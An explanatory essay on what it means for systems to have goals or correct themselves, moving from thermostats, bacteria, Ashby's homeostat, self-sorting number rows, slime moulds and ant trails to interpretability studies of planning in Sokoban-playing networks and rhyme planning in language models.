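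A system can also return to its old level without correcting any error. Suppose a thermometer in the garden controls a heater, which supplies exactly the heat that the walls will lose when the room is at 20 degrees. If the heater responds a little late to a cold front, the room cools and recovers, much as it does with integral feedback, even though nothing measures the room's temperature. If the walls become twice as leaky on a 5-degree night, the room settles at 12.5 degrees, whereas integral feedback would bring it back to 20. Biologists call this arrangement incoherent feedforward, because the same signal reaches the output by two routes with opposite effects. To distinguish it from feedback, an experimenter has to change the system's parameters, as Alon and colleagues did.

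The return to the old tumbling frequency keeps the bacterium sensitive to the next change, over a range of attractant concentrations that Biocircuits puts at more than five orders of magnitude. The return does not itself bring the bacterium any food. A swimming cell may rarely complete the return, because its own movement keeps changing what it senses. *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Dufour, Fu and colleagues, 2014) points out that integral feedback guarantees a return to the resting state only while the input remains constant.

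### The homeostat

Integral feedback works only if the heater is connected the right way round. If an electrician reverses the heater, as in the earlier example, the thermostat cools a cold room faster and faster, and adding up the error would make this worse. In 1948, the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine that could recover from such a reversal.

The machine, called the homeostat, had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sent out a current proportional to its magnet's distance from the centre, and this current pushed on the other three magnets. Depending on the direction and strength of these connections, the magnets either came back to rest at the centre after a push, or a small movement grew until they swung far out.

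When a magnet was about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and a rotary switch began stepping to new settings, whose values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The switch stopped once the magnet came back within its limits. Each of the four switches had 25 positions, giving 390,625 combinations. Di Paolo (2006) describes this as double feedback. One loop runs between the system and its surroundings, and a second changes the system's parameters when an essential variable goes out of bounds. Ashby called such a system ultrastable.

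In one demonstration, Ashby reversed the connection of a single unit. The magnet swung away from its central position, and the first new setting brought it back. After he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth worked. He also tried complications that he hadn't thought of when he designed the machine, such as joining two magnets with a glass fibre so that they had to move together. The machine became unstable, and the switches stepped until it was stable again. When he removed the fibre, it became unstable once more, because the new settings worked only with the fibre in place.

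The machine could seem to learn from punishment. Ashby wanted the second magnet to move in the opposite direction whenever he pushed the first, and if it moved the same way, he forced a third magnet to its limit. After two punishments, the second magnet moved as he wanted, and did so again in two later tests.

The same principle could make the thermostat work in the room with the reversed heater. Suppose that whenever the room is below 15 degrees and still cooling, the thermostat sets K to positive or negative at random every ten minutes, with equal probability. On a 5-degree night, the room cools to 15 degrees about 53 minutes after the electrician finishes. The first random setting has an even chance of giving K the correct sign. If it does, the room warms to 18.5 degrees and the random setting stops.

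### Is random switching a search?

The homeostat tries one setting after another and keeps the first that works. If one setting in sixteen were stable, it would need about sixteen tries on average to find one, which would count as 4 bits of optimization by Yudkowsky's measure. A computer program that generated random settings and stopped at the first acceptable one would be a simple search program. The homeostat does the same thing with magnets, so it would be odd not to call its process a search too.

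Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer also requires the system to represent a criterion. The closest thing the homeostat has is the relay that closes at 45 degrees, and whether this represents a criterion is as debatable as whether a thermostat's dial represents a temperature. In an interview for *The Santiago Boys*, the historian Andrew Pickering says that the homeostat had no representations inside it, unlike conventional robots, which form a picture of the world and act on it.

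Whatever its relay represents, the homeostat never scores or compares settings, and it stops switching once it reaches an acceptable one. It also has no model to predict what a setting will do, so it can't rule out one that would burn out a coil and end the search. It therefore searches by trial and error, without choosing deliberately.

### Numbers that sort themselves

The Bactra Review's *The Self-Made Tapestry* says Ashby was trying to show that keeping a variable steady and learning by trial and error are the same thing. It adds that this doesn't apply to embryos, which grow into the right shape the first time. Yet growing animals can recover from disturbances. When experimenters scramble the facial features of tadpoles, the features move to roughly their proper places as the tadpoles turn into frogs.

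In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) modelled such rearrangement with a row of 100 numbers. Computer programs normally sort a list with one procedure that moves all the items, but in this study each number was a "cell" that followed its own rule. Under the bubble rule, a cell swaps with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger, or with its right neighbour if that one is smaller. Under the insertion rule, a cell moves left past a larger neighbour once the cells to its left are in order. Under the selection rule, a cell's first target is the leftmost position. The cell swaps with the occupant if the occupant is larger, and otherwise its target shifts one place right. Under each rule, the row sorted itself completely.

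Zhang and colleagues then froze some cells, so that they no longer made moves of their own. When other cells could still move the frozen ones, a bubble row with one frozen cell ended with no errors, and a row with three ended with an average of 2.64 cells out of order. When nothing could move the frozen cells, one frozen cell left an average of 1.91 cells out of order in a bubble row and 1.0 in a selection row. In every case, the self-sorting rows ended with fewer errors than conventional programs did with the same damage.

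The bubble figure arises because cells in a bubble row can swap only with their neighbours, so an immovable cell divides the row in two. Each part sorts itself, which leaves at most two errors, one on either side of the immovable cell. Cells in a selection row can swap with distant cells, so they can get past it.

### Delayed gratification

Zhang and colleagues' most striking claim concerns what they call delayed gratification, or moving away from a goal temporarily in order to gain more later. They measured progress by "sortedness", the percentage of cells that are larger than the cell on their left, counting the first cell as correct. Sortedness sometimes fell before it rose further. Their index subtracts each fall from the rise that follows and divides the result by the fall.

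A row of four shows how this happens under the bubble rule:

| Row | Sortedness | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 75% | 3 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 50% | 2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 75% | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100% | 0 |

The first swap lowers sortedness by 25 points, and the next two raise it by 50, so the index is 1.

A random walk would also move backwards at times, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether the index depended on the number of frozen cells. Its average rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.37 with three in bubble rows, and from 1.1 to 1.19 in insertion rows. Selection rows showed no clear trend. Zhang and colleagues concluded that bubble and insertion rows backtrack more when they meet frozen cells. They found this remarkable because the rules include no step for monitoring progress or dealing with a cell that doesn't move.

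One objection is that the phrase adds nothing to the algorithm, and the last column of the table supports this objection. A swap between neighbours changes the order of only that pair, and cells in bubble and insertion rows swap only when the pair is in the wrong order. Every swap therefore reduces the number of wrongly ordered pairs by exactly one, with or without frozen cells. By this measure the rows never move away from sorted order, and the setbacks appear only when progress is measured by adjacent cells alone.

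The trend with damage is also weaker evidence than it seems. Undamaged bubble-sort rows already scored about two thirds as high on the index as rows with three frozen cells, and undamaged insertion-sort rows scored more than nine tenths as high. Because the index is a ratio of gains to losses, a higher value can reflect smaller losses rather than more backtracking. In people, delaying gratification means passing up a smaller reward for a larger one, but no cell in these rows ever compares two such options.

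Zhang and colleagues accept that "there is no magic here" and that everything follows from the rules, but argue that understanding a system's parts can give people a false sense of knowing what it will do, and that they often need other concepts to predict it. This is a fair defence of their experiments, since few people would have thought of freezing cells in a sorting program, but a weaker defence of the phrase, because counting wrongly ordered pairs explains the setbacks without it. In *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, forum user vladiim objects that a row of independent cells is no longer the original algorithm. That is true, but Zhang and colleagues found the same setbacks in the conventional versions.

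They also describe their cells' rules as "purely open-loop with no feedback". This is right about the row as a whole, because no cell measures how well sorted the row is. But there is negative feedback between neighbours, because each cell compares itself with another before it moves, and a wrongly ordered pair causes the swap that corrects it.

### Three kinds of self-correction

People use "self-correction" to mean cancelling a deviation, changing the rule that produced it, or recognising that the set point is wrong. All the systems in this section cancel deviations, at least within limits. Only the homeostat and the coin-tossing thermostat clearly change the rule, and none of the systems recognises when its set point is wrong.

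| System | What it corrects | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room with integral feedback | Distance from 20 degrees | Amount of heating | The dial |
| Bacterium | Shift in tumbling frequency | Methyl groups on receptors | Enzyme levels |
| Self-sorting row | Cells in the wrong order | Positions of the cells | Each cell's rule |
| Homeostat | Magnets far from the centre | Connections between units | The 45-degree limit |

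The border between the first two kinds depends partly on what we count as the rule. Someone who watched only the room's temperature could say that integral feedback rewrites the thermostat's rule, because a room at 20 degrees got heating of 1.5 yesterday and gets 2.0 today. Conversely, Ashby pointed out that if we count the positions of the switches among its variables, his homeostat follows one set of laws throughout, as an ordinary stable system does.

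Reversing the heater, so that a stronger signal cools the room, still distinguishes integral feedback from the coin-tossing thermostat in practice. Integral feedback changes how much heat the room gets, but it always sends the heater a stronger signal when the room is colder, which after the reversal makes the room colder still. The coin-tossing thermostat can change the direction of its response and recover.

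A faulty sensor tests for the third kind. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and its sensor reads two degrees too high, integral feedback will bring the room to exactly 18 degrees in any weather. The better the thermostat cancels deviations, the more reliably it holds the wrong temperature. Bacteria with too little CheR return just as reliably to a low tumbling frequency. When Zhang and colleagues mixed cells that sorted upwards with cells that sorted downwards, the rows settled at a sortedness of between 38 and 74 per cent, and no cell changed the direction in which it sorted.

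Barkai and Leibler note that a cell could change its resting activity over longer periods by making more or less of an enzyme. Similarly, a second device could turn the thermostat's dial until the owner's skin reached a target temperature. This device would correct the thermostat's set point, but only by reducing the error in skin temperature, and the target for skin temperature would stay fixed. A third device could adjust that target, but it would have a fixed target of its own.

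Unlike a thermostat, an owner who is shivering beside a thermometer that reads 20 degrees can suspect the thermometer, because she has other evidence of the cold. She can also turn up the dial, because she knows why she wanted 20 degrees. A thermostat with two sensors could detect that they disagree, but the readings alone would not be enough to determine which sensor was wrong or whether 20 degrees was worth maintaining.

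## How error reduction can look like coordination

A system can look like a team carrying out a plan when each of its many parts reduces its own error and that error depends on what neighbouring parts are doing.

### Three numbers that come to agree

Three units in a line hold the numbers 2, 5 and 11. At every step, each unit moves towards each of its neighbours by a quarter of the difference between them. The first unit is 3 below its only neighbour, so it rises by 0.75. The middle unit falls by 0.75 towards the first and rises by 1.5 towards the third, and the third falls by 1.5. The numbers are now 2.75, 5.75 and 9.5. Another step gives 3.5, 5.94 and 8.56, and with more steps all three approach 6, the average of the starting numbers.

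The units reach the average without any of them calculating it, though an onlooker might think they had pooled their numbers and agreed on a fair compromise. The two units at the ends have no access to each other's numbers. The result is the average because every difference raises one number exactly as much as it lowers the other, so the total stays at 18. *AI-Driven Consensus* (2025) gives the same argument for the continuous version of the rule, in any network whose members influence each other equally in both directions.

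We can measure the total disagreement as half the sum of the squared differences between neighbours:

E = ½[(x₂ − x₁)² + (x₃ − x₂)²]

The disagreement E falls from 22.5 to about 11.5 in the first step and to 6.4 in the second. The slope of E with respect to x₁ is x₁ − x₂, so when the first unit moves a quarter of the way towards its neighbour, it takes a step of gradient descent on E, as do the other two units when they move. *Finding Consensus in Multi-Agent Networks Using Heat Kernel Pagerank* (2015) credits the control theorists Olfati-Saber and Murray with recasting agreement as the minimisation of such a quantity. But the steps must be small enough. If each unit moved by the full sum of its differences from its neighbours, the numbers would go to 5, 8, 5 and then to 8, 2, 8, and the disagreement would soon grow.

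E is zero whenever all three units are equal, whether at 6 or at 600, so it does not determine the value they agree on. That value depends on details of the rule. If each unit moved a quarter of the way towards the average of its neighbours, the middle unit's starting number would count double and all three would settle at 5.75. *Discontinuous Dynamical Systems* (2009) describes a rule that leads to the midpoint between the highest and lowest starting numbers, which here is 6.5. If the third unit never moved, the others would join it at 11.

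Like E, half the sum of the squared distances from the average shrinks, falling from 21 to about 11.4 in the first step. *On Lyapunov functions and gradient flow structures in linear consensus systems* (2014) shows that when the units move continuously, their path is steepest descent on either quantity, depending on how we measure distance. Three equal metal blocks at 2, 5 and 11 degrees, with thin bars conducting heat between neighbours, would follow the same continuous rule, though few people would say that the blocks cooperate.

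### A slime mould in a maze

The slime mould *Physarum* can find its way through a maze. Nakagaki, Yamada and Tóth reported this in *Intelligence: Maze-solving by an amoeboid organism* (2000). They filled a maze with pieces of the mould, which merged, and put oatmeal at two places. A few hours later the mould had withdrawn from everywhere except the shortest path between the two. According to *Path finding by tube morphogenesis in an amoeboid organism* (2001), the parts in dead ends shrink first, and then only one of the remaining tubes survives.

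The mould is a network of tubes with fluid flowing through them. Tubes that carry more flow thicken, and the rest shrink. Bonifaci, Mehlhorn and Varma (2011), in *Physarum Can Compute Shortest Paths*, study a model that biologists proposed in 2007. One unit of fluid per unit of time enters at one food source and leaves at the other. A tube of length L and width D, with a pressure difference Δ between its ends, carries the flow

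Q = DΔ/L

and its width changes at the rate

dD/dt = |Q| − D

Each tube therefore has an error, the difference between its flow and its width, and its width changes to reduce that error. The reference value keeps changing because a tube's flow depends on the widths of all the other tubes.

Suppose two tubes of lengths 1 and 2 run side by side, each with a width of 0.5. The short one carries two thirds of the flow, so it thickens, and the long one carries one third, so it thins. The long tube then carries even less, and its width falls to 0.06 after 5 units of time and 0.005 after 10.

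A short proof shows that the longer of two such tubes always disappears. Dividing the growth rule by D and multiplying by L gives L × d(ln D)/dt = Δ − L for each tube. Both tubes have the same Δ, so it cancels when we subtract one equation from the other:

d/dt (L₂ ln D₂ − L₁ ln D₁) = L₁ − L₂

If the second tube is longer, the right side is a negative constant, so the quantity in brackets falls indefinitely. Because the total width tends to 1, ln D₁ cannot rise indefinitely, so ln D₂ must keep falling and the second tube shrinks to nothing. Miyaji and Ohnishi had already used this quantity when they analysed parallel tubes in 2007.

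A maze is harder, because its tubes meet at junctions and the flow in some of them may change direction. Bonifaci and his co-authors proved that the following quantity falls whenever the network is out of balance:

V = (1/C) Σ LD + (C₀ − 1)²

The sum adds up length times width over all the tubes. C is the smallest total width of tubes whose removal would separate the two food sources, and C₀ is the total width of the tubes at the first source. V can never be negative, so it cannot keep falling at a steady rate, and every tube's error must therefore approach zero. The proof then shows that the pressure difference between the food sources approaches the length of the shortest path, and that every tube off that path shrinks away. If several paths tie for shortest, the theorem guarantees only that the flow ends up somewhere among them.

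Nothing in the mould calculates V, which Bonifaci and his co-authors found by analysing parallel tubes, running simulations and guessing. They list five quantities that always decrease when the tubes are parallel, so an onlooker who says the mould is minimising something has at least five candidates.

The theorem requires every tube to have some width at the start. A corridor with no mould in it carries no flow and stays empty, however short it is. Even a very thin tube is enough, though. Suppose a tube of length 2 and width 1 carries the whole flow of 1, and someone adds a tube of length 1 and width 0.01. The new tube carries a flow of about 0.02, twice its width, so it grows and eventually carries almost all the flow.

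This recovery depends on the growth rule. Biologists have also suggested replacing |Q| with |Q|^γ/(1 + |Q|^γ), and Bonifaci and colleagues leave open whether networks with other rules converge. If γ is 2, the established long tube settles at a width of 0.5. A new short tube of width 0.01 then carries a flow of 0.04, but the rule supports a width of only 0.0015, so the short tube withers and the network keeps using the long one. Ants can get stuck on a longer path in much the same way.

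### Ants on a bridge

Argentine ants lay pheromone, a scent, as they walk, and they tend to take the path that smells stronger. If a bridge between their nest and some food has two branches of equal length, most of the ants still end up on the same one. Dorigo, Di Caro and Gambardella, in *Ant Algorithms for Discrete Optimization*, give a formula that matches the experiments. When U ants have used the upper branch and L the lower, the probability that the next ant takes the upper one is

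(U + k)^h / [(U + k)^h + (L + k)^h]

with k about 20 and h about 2. If the first ten ants all happen to take the upper branch, the next ant does so with a probability of 69 per cent. After a hundred, the figure is 97 per cent.

This is positive feedback, since a small departure from an even split causes a larger one. The averaging units instead shrink the differences between them. The mould combines the two, because each tube reduces its own error while the difference between long and short tubes grows.

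In *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant* (Goss, Aron and Deneubourg, 1989), ants could travel between their nest and food by two branches, one longer than the other. Suppose the short branch takes one minute to cross and the long branch takes two. Two ants set out together, one on each branch. The ant on the short branch reaches the food first and finds scent only on the branch she has just used, so she will probably go back the same way. By the time she is home, the short branch has been crossed twice and the long branch once. Later ants therefore tend to choose the short branch and add to its scent.

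*Inspiration for optimization from social insect behaviour* (Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz, 2000) reports experiments with two branches, one twice as long as the other. When both branches were open from the start, the colony selected the short one in most of 14 experiments. In another 18, the short branch opened 30 minutes after the long one, and the colonies kept using the long one.

The formula explains why. If 200 ants have crossed the long branch before the short one opens, the next ant has a less than 1 per cent chance of taking the short one. *Ants Can Learn to Forage on One-Way Trails* adds that a short cut taken by a few workers by chance could not compete with the established trail. The colony could switch only if the scent faded quickly, but Bonabeau and colleagues report that in this species it lasts too long. Programmers who use simulated ants to solve routing problems make the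 scent evaporate faster than it does in nature. Some species have short-lived trails, which *Key Factors for the Emergence of Collective Decision in Invertebrates* describes as better suited to food that soon disappears.

The late branch shows that the colony strengthens whichever path gets an early lead, rather than comparing the two lengths and moving to the shorter path. If it compared lengths, the order in which the paths opened would not matter for long. When both open together, the shorter one usually gets the lead. Under Flint's definition, heavy use of the short branch is a target state, but its basin of attraction excludes every state in which the long branch already has a strong trail.

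Colonies of another species, *Lasius niger*, also choose the shorter of two paths, but mostly through a different mechanism, which the choice alone would not reveal. Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992), in *Trails and U-turns in the selection of a path*, compared mathematical models with laboratory results and found that ants turning back partway contributed much more to the choice than trail-laying in both directions.

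### Whose goal is it?

We could attribute the goal of finding the short path to each ant, to the colony, or to nothing at all. The individual ant is a poor candidate because, as Dorigo and colleagues point out, a single ant can get from the nest to the food, but only the colony finds the shortest path. An ant may not even register that it has come to a fork. In *Do Ants Need to Estimate the Geometrical Properties of Trail Bifurcations*, robots programmed only to wander and avoid obstacles behaved at forks much as Argentine ants do.

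People can coordinate by representing a shared outcome. Two friends carrying a sofa upstairs both know where it is going, so each can adjust to the other. The philosopher Michael Bratman calls this shared intention. Roughly, each friend intends that they move the sofa together, partly because the other does. Their plans also fit together, and both know all this. Ants on a bridge don't seem to need to represent a shared outcome.

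Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022), in *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*, argue that actions can have a collective goal without a shared intention, as long as some state, structure or situation coordinates the actions in a way that would normally help bring the outcome about. They compare two pairs of hunters. Two villagers who don't know of each other approach a bear from opposite sides of a mountain and happen to shoot at the same moment, while two friends go out together and wait in the same tree. In both cases it takes both shots to kill the bear. All four hunters aim to kill a bear, but only the friends' actions are coordinated, so only theirs have this as a collective goal.

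Scent marks can coordinate ants' foraging. Butterfill and Sinigaglia attribute the goal to the actions rather than to an agent, so we can accept that the foraging has a collective goal without deciding whether a colony wants anything. But their condition for a collective goal is easy to meet. The bars between the metal blocks are also a structure that normally helps to bring about a common temperature, and only the assumption that conducting heat is not an action excludes the blocks. Butterfill and Sinigaglia also report that audiences disagree about nearly every example, and that some people insist the two villagers act jointly too.

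Prediction provides a stronger case for treating the group as a unit. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, treat a group as an agent when viewing its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all, who voted on how much their country would pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the results with a model that had one agent per country. When the median vote decided, the model's total error across the countries was 0.142, compared with 1.248 for a prediction that ignored the change. When one randomly chosen citizen decided, the model did worse than that simple prediction, with an error of 5.077 against 4.645. Whether it was useful to treat a country as an agent therefore depended on how the votes were combined.

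A group can also have a goal that none of its members has. For example, a learning program can have two parts, a critic that reduces the error in its predictions of reward and an actor that chooses whatever the critic rates highly. Neither part maximises reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the pair can be accurately modelled as a single agent that does. Biologists have made similar claims about insects. *An Exploration of the Social Brain Hypothesis in Insects* finds Thomas Seeley's case convincing that the workers in a honeybee swarm are like the sensory units of a "collective brain".

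The same framework also provides an argument against calling the group an agent. Jørgensen and his co-authors call something a non-trivial agent only if some change in how the rest of the system works would lead it to adopt a different policy, a condition similar to Kenton and colleagues' test. They prove that members whose own policies never change cannot form a non-trivial agent, as long as the description of the group distinguishes all the circumstances it acts on. Each averaging unit follows the same rule whatever happens. If someone reversed the direction of every unit's moves, the numbers would spread further and further apart, and neither the units nor the group would change policy to prevent it. The argument applies to ants only to the extent that their rules are also fixed.

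Attributing a goal to a group doesn't always give the best predictions. Assuming that the colony wants the shortest path predicts most of the 14 experiments in which both branches opened together, but fails in the 18 in which the short branch opened late. The rule about scent predicts both results. Someone who takes Dennett's view can therefore deny that the colony has this goal and still accept that a country that decides by median vote has one.

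### Changing the outcome but not the signals

We can test whether a group is coordinating around an outcome by changing the outcome it needs while keeping each member's local signals the same. Suppose the three units are instruments, and their owner decides to use the middle reading, 5, because one extreme reading skews the average. The differences between neighbours have not changed, so the units still go to 6. Three people with the same numbers, trying to find a useful common figure, could settle on 5 instead.

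A group can respond to a change only if at least one member learns of it, and that member must learn of it by a route that the local rule doesn't use. For example, one person might read a note from the owner while everybody's number stays the same.

Opening the late branch comes close to such a test. It changed which path was best for the colony but left the scent on the long branch unchanged, and the colonies did not switch. As with the overtrained rats, failing to adjust does not prove that nothing in the colony registered the better path. The modelled mould did switch when we added a thin, short tube, but this is not evidence of a shared goal, because the new tube changed the flow, which is what each tube responds to.

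Poisoned food seems to offer a cleaner test, though the poison's effects on the ants complicate it. In the field experiments of *Ants evade harmful food by active abandonment*, Argentine ants built up trails across bridges to feeders of sugar water. The experimenters then replaced the sugar water at one of two bridges with a version containing boric acid, which is toxic but palatable to the ants. The food still attracted foragers but now harmed the colony, and the ants abandoned it. Boric acid also acts on the ants that drink it, and sick or dying ants could give their nestmates new local signals. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to make the food worthless to the colony without affecting the ants that collect it or the nestmates they meet.

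Passing the test would not show whether the goal belongs to the group or to one of its members. Suppose only one of the three people reads the owner's note, and the other two copy whatever number she writes. The group's answer changes from 6 to 5, although only she represents the new outcome. If she left before the owner's next note arrived, the other two would go on copying the old number.

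## Goals in trained neural networks

Most of the systems described so far reduce an error while they run, but a neural network's best-known error reduction happens beforehand, in training. A language model, for instance, gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. During training, a program checks what probability the network gave to the token that comes next in an existing text. If it was 0.25, the error is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39, and gradient descent adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, so that the probability rises a little. When someone later asks the trained network for a new poem, the weights stay the same, and the training error is undefined because there is no existing next token to compare the output with.

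Networks that learn from rewards can work without them after training. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. It lost 0.1 points for every move and gained 1 point for each box on a target and 10 for finishing a level. Training used these points to adjust the network's weights, but its input is a picture of the board, so the trained network plays without receiving any points.

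### What training leaves behind

Training explains a network's behaviour much as natural selection explains why a woodpecker hunts for grubs. That may be enough to give the behaviour a goal on Wright's historical account. But we can't tell from this explanation alone whether any part of the finished network represents an outcome or compares ways of reaching it. Gradient descent favours any weights that lower the error, and a large collection of useful responses may lower it as much as an internal search would.

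Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, suggest why language models might mostly learn responses. Planning is demanding, because a network has to choose a later word and also learn, separately for each kind of text, how to lead up to it. The usual training method may also reduce the pressure to plan. Suppose the next words in a training text are "an accountant", and the network would have written "a". The network still makes its next prediction from the text's "an", so it never has to continue from its own mistake. Hanna and Ameisen expect more pressure to plan in networks that have to deal with the consequences of their own outputs, as some networks trained on rewards do.

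The case for search is strongest when a task has too many situations to learn one by one. The Sokoban network has 1.29 million weights and trained on 900,000 levels, yet it also solves levels outside its training set, where one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. A compact procedure for finding routes would work on both old and new levels. But even a network that searches might search for something other than what earned points in training. If every target in training is pink, a network that searches for pink squares scores as well as one that searches for targets, much like the mouse that finds cheese by following yellow.

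Training leaves traces inside a network. Xu and Rivera's classifier for language models could detect whether training had counted the error on every token or on only one, even for models trained on a new set of maths problems. Detecting how a network was trained doesn't show that it has a goal. Better evidence of a goal would be behaviour that changes appropriately when someone changes the goal or the surroundings, together with an internal state that alters the behaviour when edited.

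### A network that pushes boxes

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there. In 2019 Arthur Guez and his colleagues showed that a network could play very well after learning only from rewards, with no model of the game and no search program. Six extra steps of computation at the start of a level raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent. Guez and his colleagues took such results as signs of planning, but their only evidence was the network's behaviour.

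Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of the same design. They counted a network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. To find plans, they used linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict something from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the network would push a box off it and, if so, in which direction it would next do so. The probe did far better than a similar formula applied to the board itself, so the network had done some of the computation. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, they first formed a direct route that could not work, and then a longer one that could.

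A probe may pick up information that the network never uses, so Taufeeque, Quirke and their co-authors edited the network's activity to change each probe's prediction and checked whether the next action changed accordingly.

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy (F1 score, out of 100) | Edits that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% |
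| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The box probe could predict moves up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90 per cent accuracy, and edits based on it often worked. They mostly failed when the new push would have trapped the box. When the experimenters counted an edit as successful if it could produce any one of the alternative directions, the success rate rose to 82.5 per cent. The other three probes also predicted the future fairly well, which on its own would have suggested that they too had found parts of a plan, but editing what they had found made little difference.

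Bush and colleagues had more success changing the player's route. They built levels with a short and a long way round and edited the network's activity to favour the long one. In the third layer, this worked in 98.8 per cent of cases for the player's route and 80.6 per cent for a box's route, compared with 27.8 and 4.1 per cent for edits based on random formulas. The two studies' results probably differ because of what the player was doing. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the activity representing the player's route affects the next move only when the player isn't pushing a box. In Bush and colleagues' levels, the player was walking to another part of the grid.

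The 2025 study also identified much of the mechanism. The network stores its plan in 59 of its 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square. A high number in a "right" channel means the network will push a box on that square to the right. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the success rate by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. To compare equal numbers of channels, the experimenters also erased a random 37 of the plan channels, which cut the success rate by 41.3 per cent.

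The network builds its plans from both ends. One set of weights starts paths beside the boxes and the targets, and another extends them square by square, with a bias toward straight lines over turns. Walls produce negative numbers, which travel back along a path and erase its last steps so that a different route can form. Where two paths conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make the path-extending weights 1.4 times as large, which let the network solve a level of 40 by 40 squares although it had trained only on levels of 10 by 10.

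This makes the network an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense only if it represents a criterion for choosing between plans. In 2024, Taufeeque, Quirke and their co-authors looked for a value attached to each plan and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the best. The later discovery that stronger paths suppress weaker ones makes that conclusion less certain, because a path's strength might serve as a rough score.

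The network adjusts well to changes in its surroundings. The targets are in different places in every level, and its routes still lead to them. When the experimenters stopped forcing a poor plan on it, it usually formed and followed a better one. But it wouldn't adjust to a change in what the targets are worth. If the puzzle's owner decided that one of the four targets no longer counted, the network would still fill all four, because a picture of the board doesn't include that information. The plan is a state that an experimenter can edit, but the preference for boxes on targets seems to be built into the weights that start paths there.

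### A rhyme chosen in advance

A language model can receive a new goal in words, but it writes its answer one token at a time, and it may not be obvious whether it has prepared for later tokens. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic used rhyme to test this. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features (patterns of internal activity with a recognisable meaning) for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

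This alone would be only a correlation, so the researchers also changed the features directly. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote towards "habit" instead. They also activated the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems. In 70 per cent of cases the next line ended with that word, and the model often wrote a different sentence to lead up to it. The same edit at other points in the poem had no effect. The features therefore helped to determine the line. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some.

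Hanna and Ameisen made the standard for planning explicit. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word (forward planning) and to write something beforehand that makes the word fit (backward planning). A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "an" before it can write "accountant". Among five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights, only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it, while the smallest two always wrote "a". Features for the later word helped to cause the choice between "a" and "an". When these features were removed, the models wrote "an" less reliably, and when they were made five times as strong, models that had failed did much better.

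The same models showed little backward planning in couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen edited the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme up to about 40 per cent of the time. But the words before the new rhyme suited it no better than the words the models had originally written. The models mostly began the second line without planning a particular ending and retrieved the rhyme near the end of the line.

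In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared three families of models. In the largest model of each, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break. They replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the replacement redirected the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of attempts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect because those models continued to use the last word of the first line. Five of Gemma's attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another, accounted for most of the transfer to the line break. *What's the plan?* reports that steering can change the rhyme in many models. The two results are compatible because a model can use rhyme information without storing it at the line break.

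A rhyme chosen in advance therefore passes both tests in some models, but on a small scale, because the target is one word and matters only until the line ends.

### Ability and willingness

A language model that fails at a longer task may be unable to do it or may not make full use of what it can do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its resources and capabilities for a given goal, and score it as

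(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks. Choosing at random gives 15 centimetres on average, and the model manages 16.2. We calculate from its performance on measuring alone that it could have reached 17.4. Its score is its gain over random choice divided by the gain it could have made, which is 1.2/2.4, or 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the ability it has, although its tower will be shorter.

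Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. The models measured the heights of blocks, and each measurement had a random error of about a tenth of the block's height, so they had to measure repeatedly to get a good estimate. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and started building instead. The length of the preceding text did not explain the difference.

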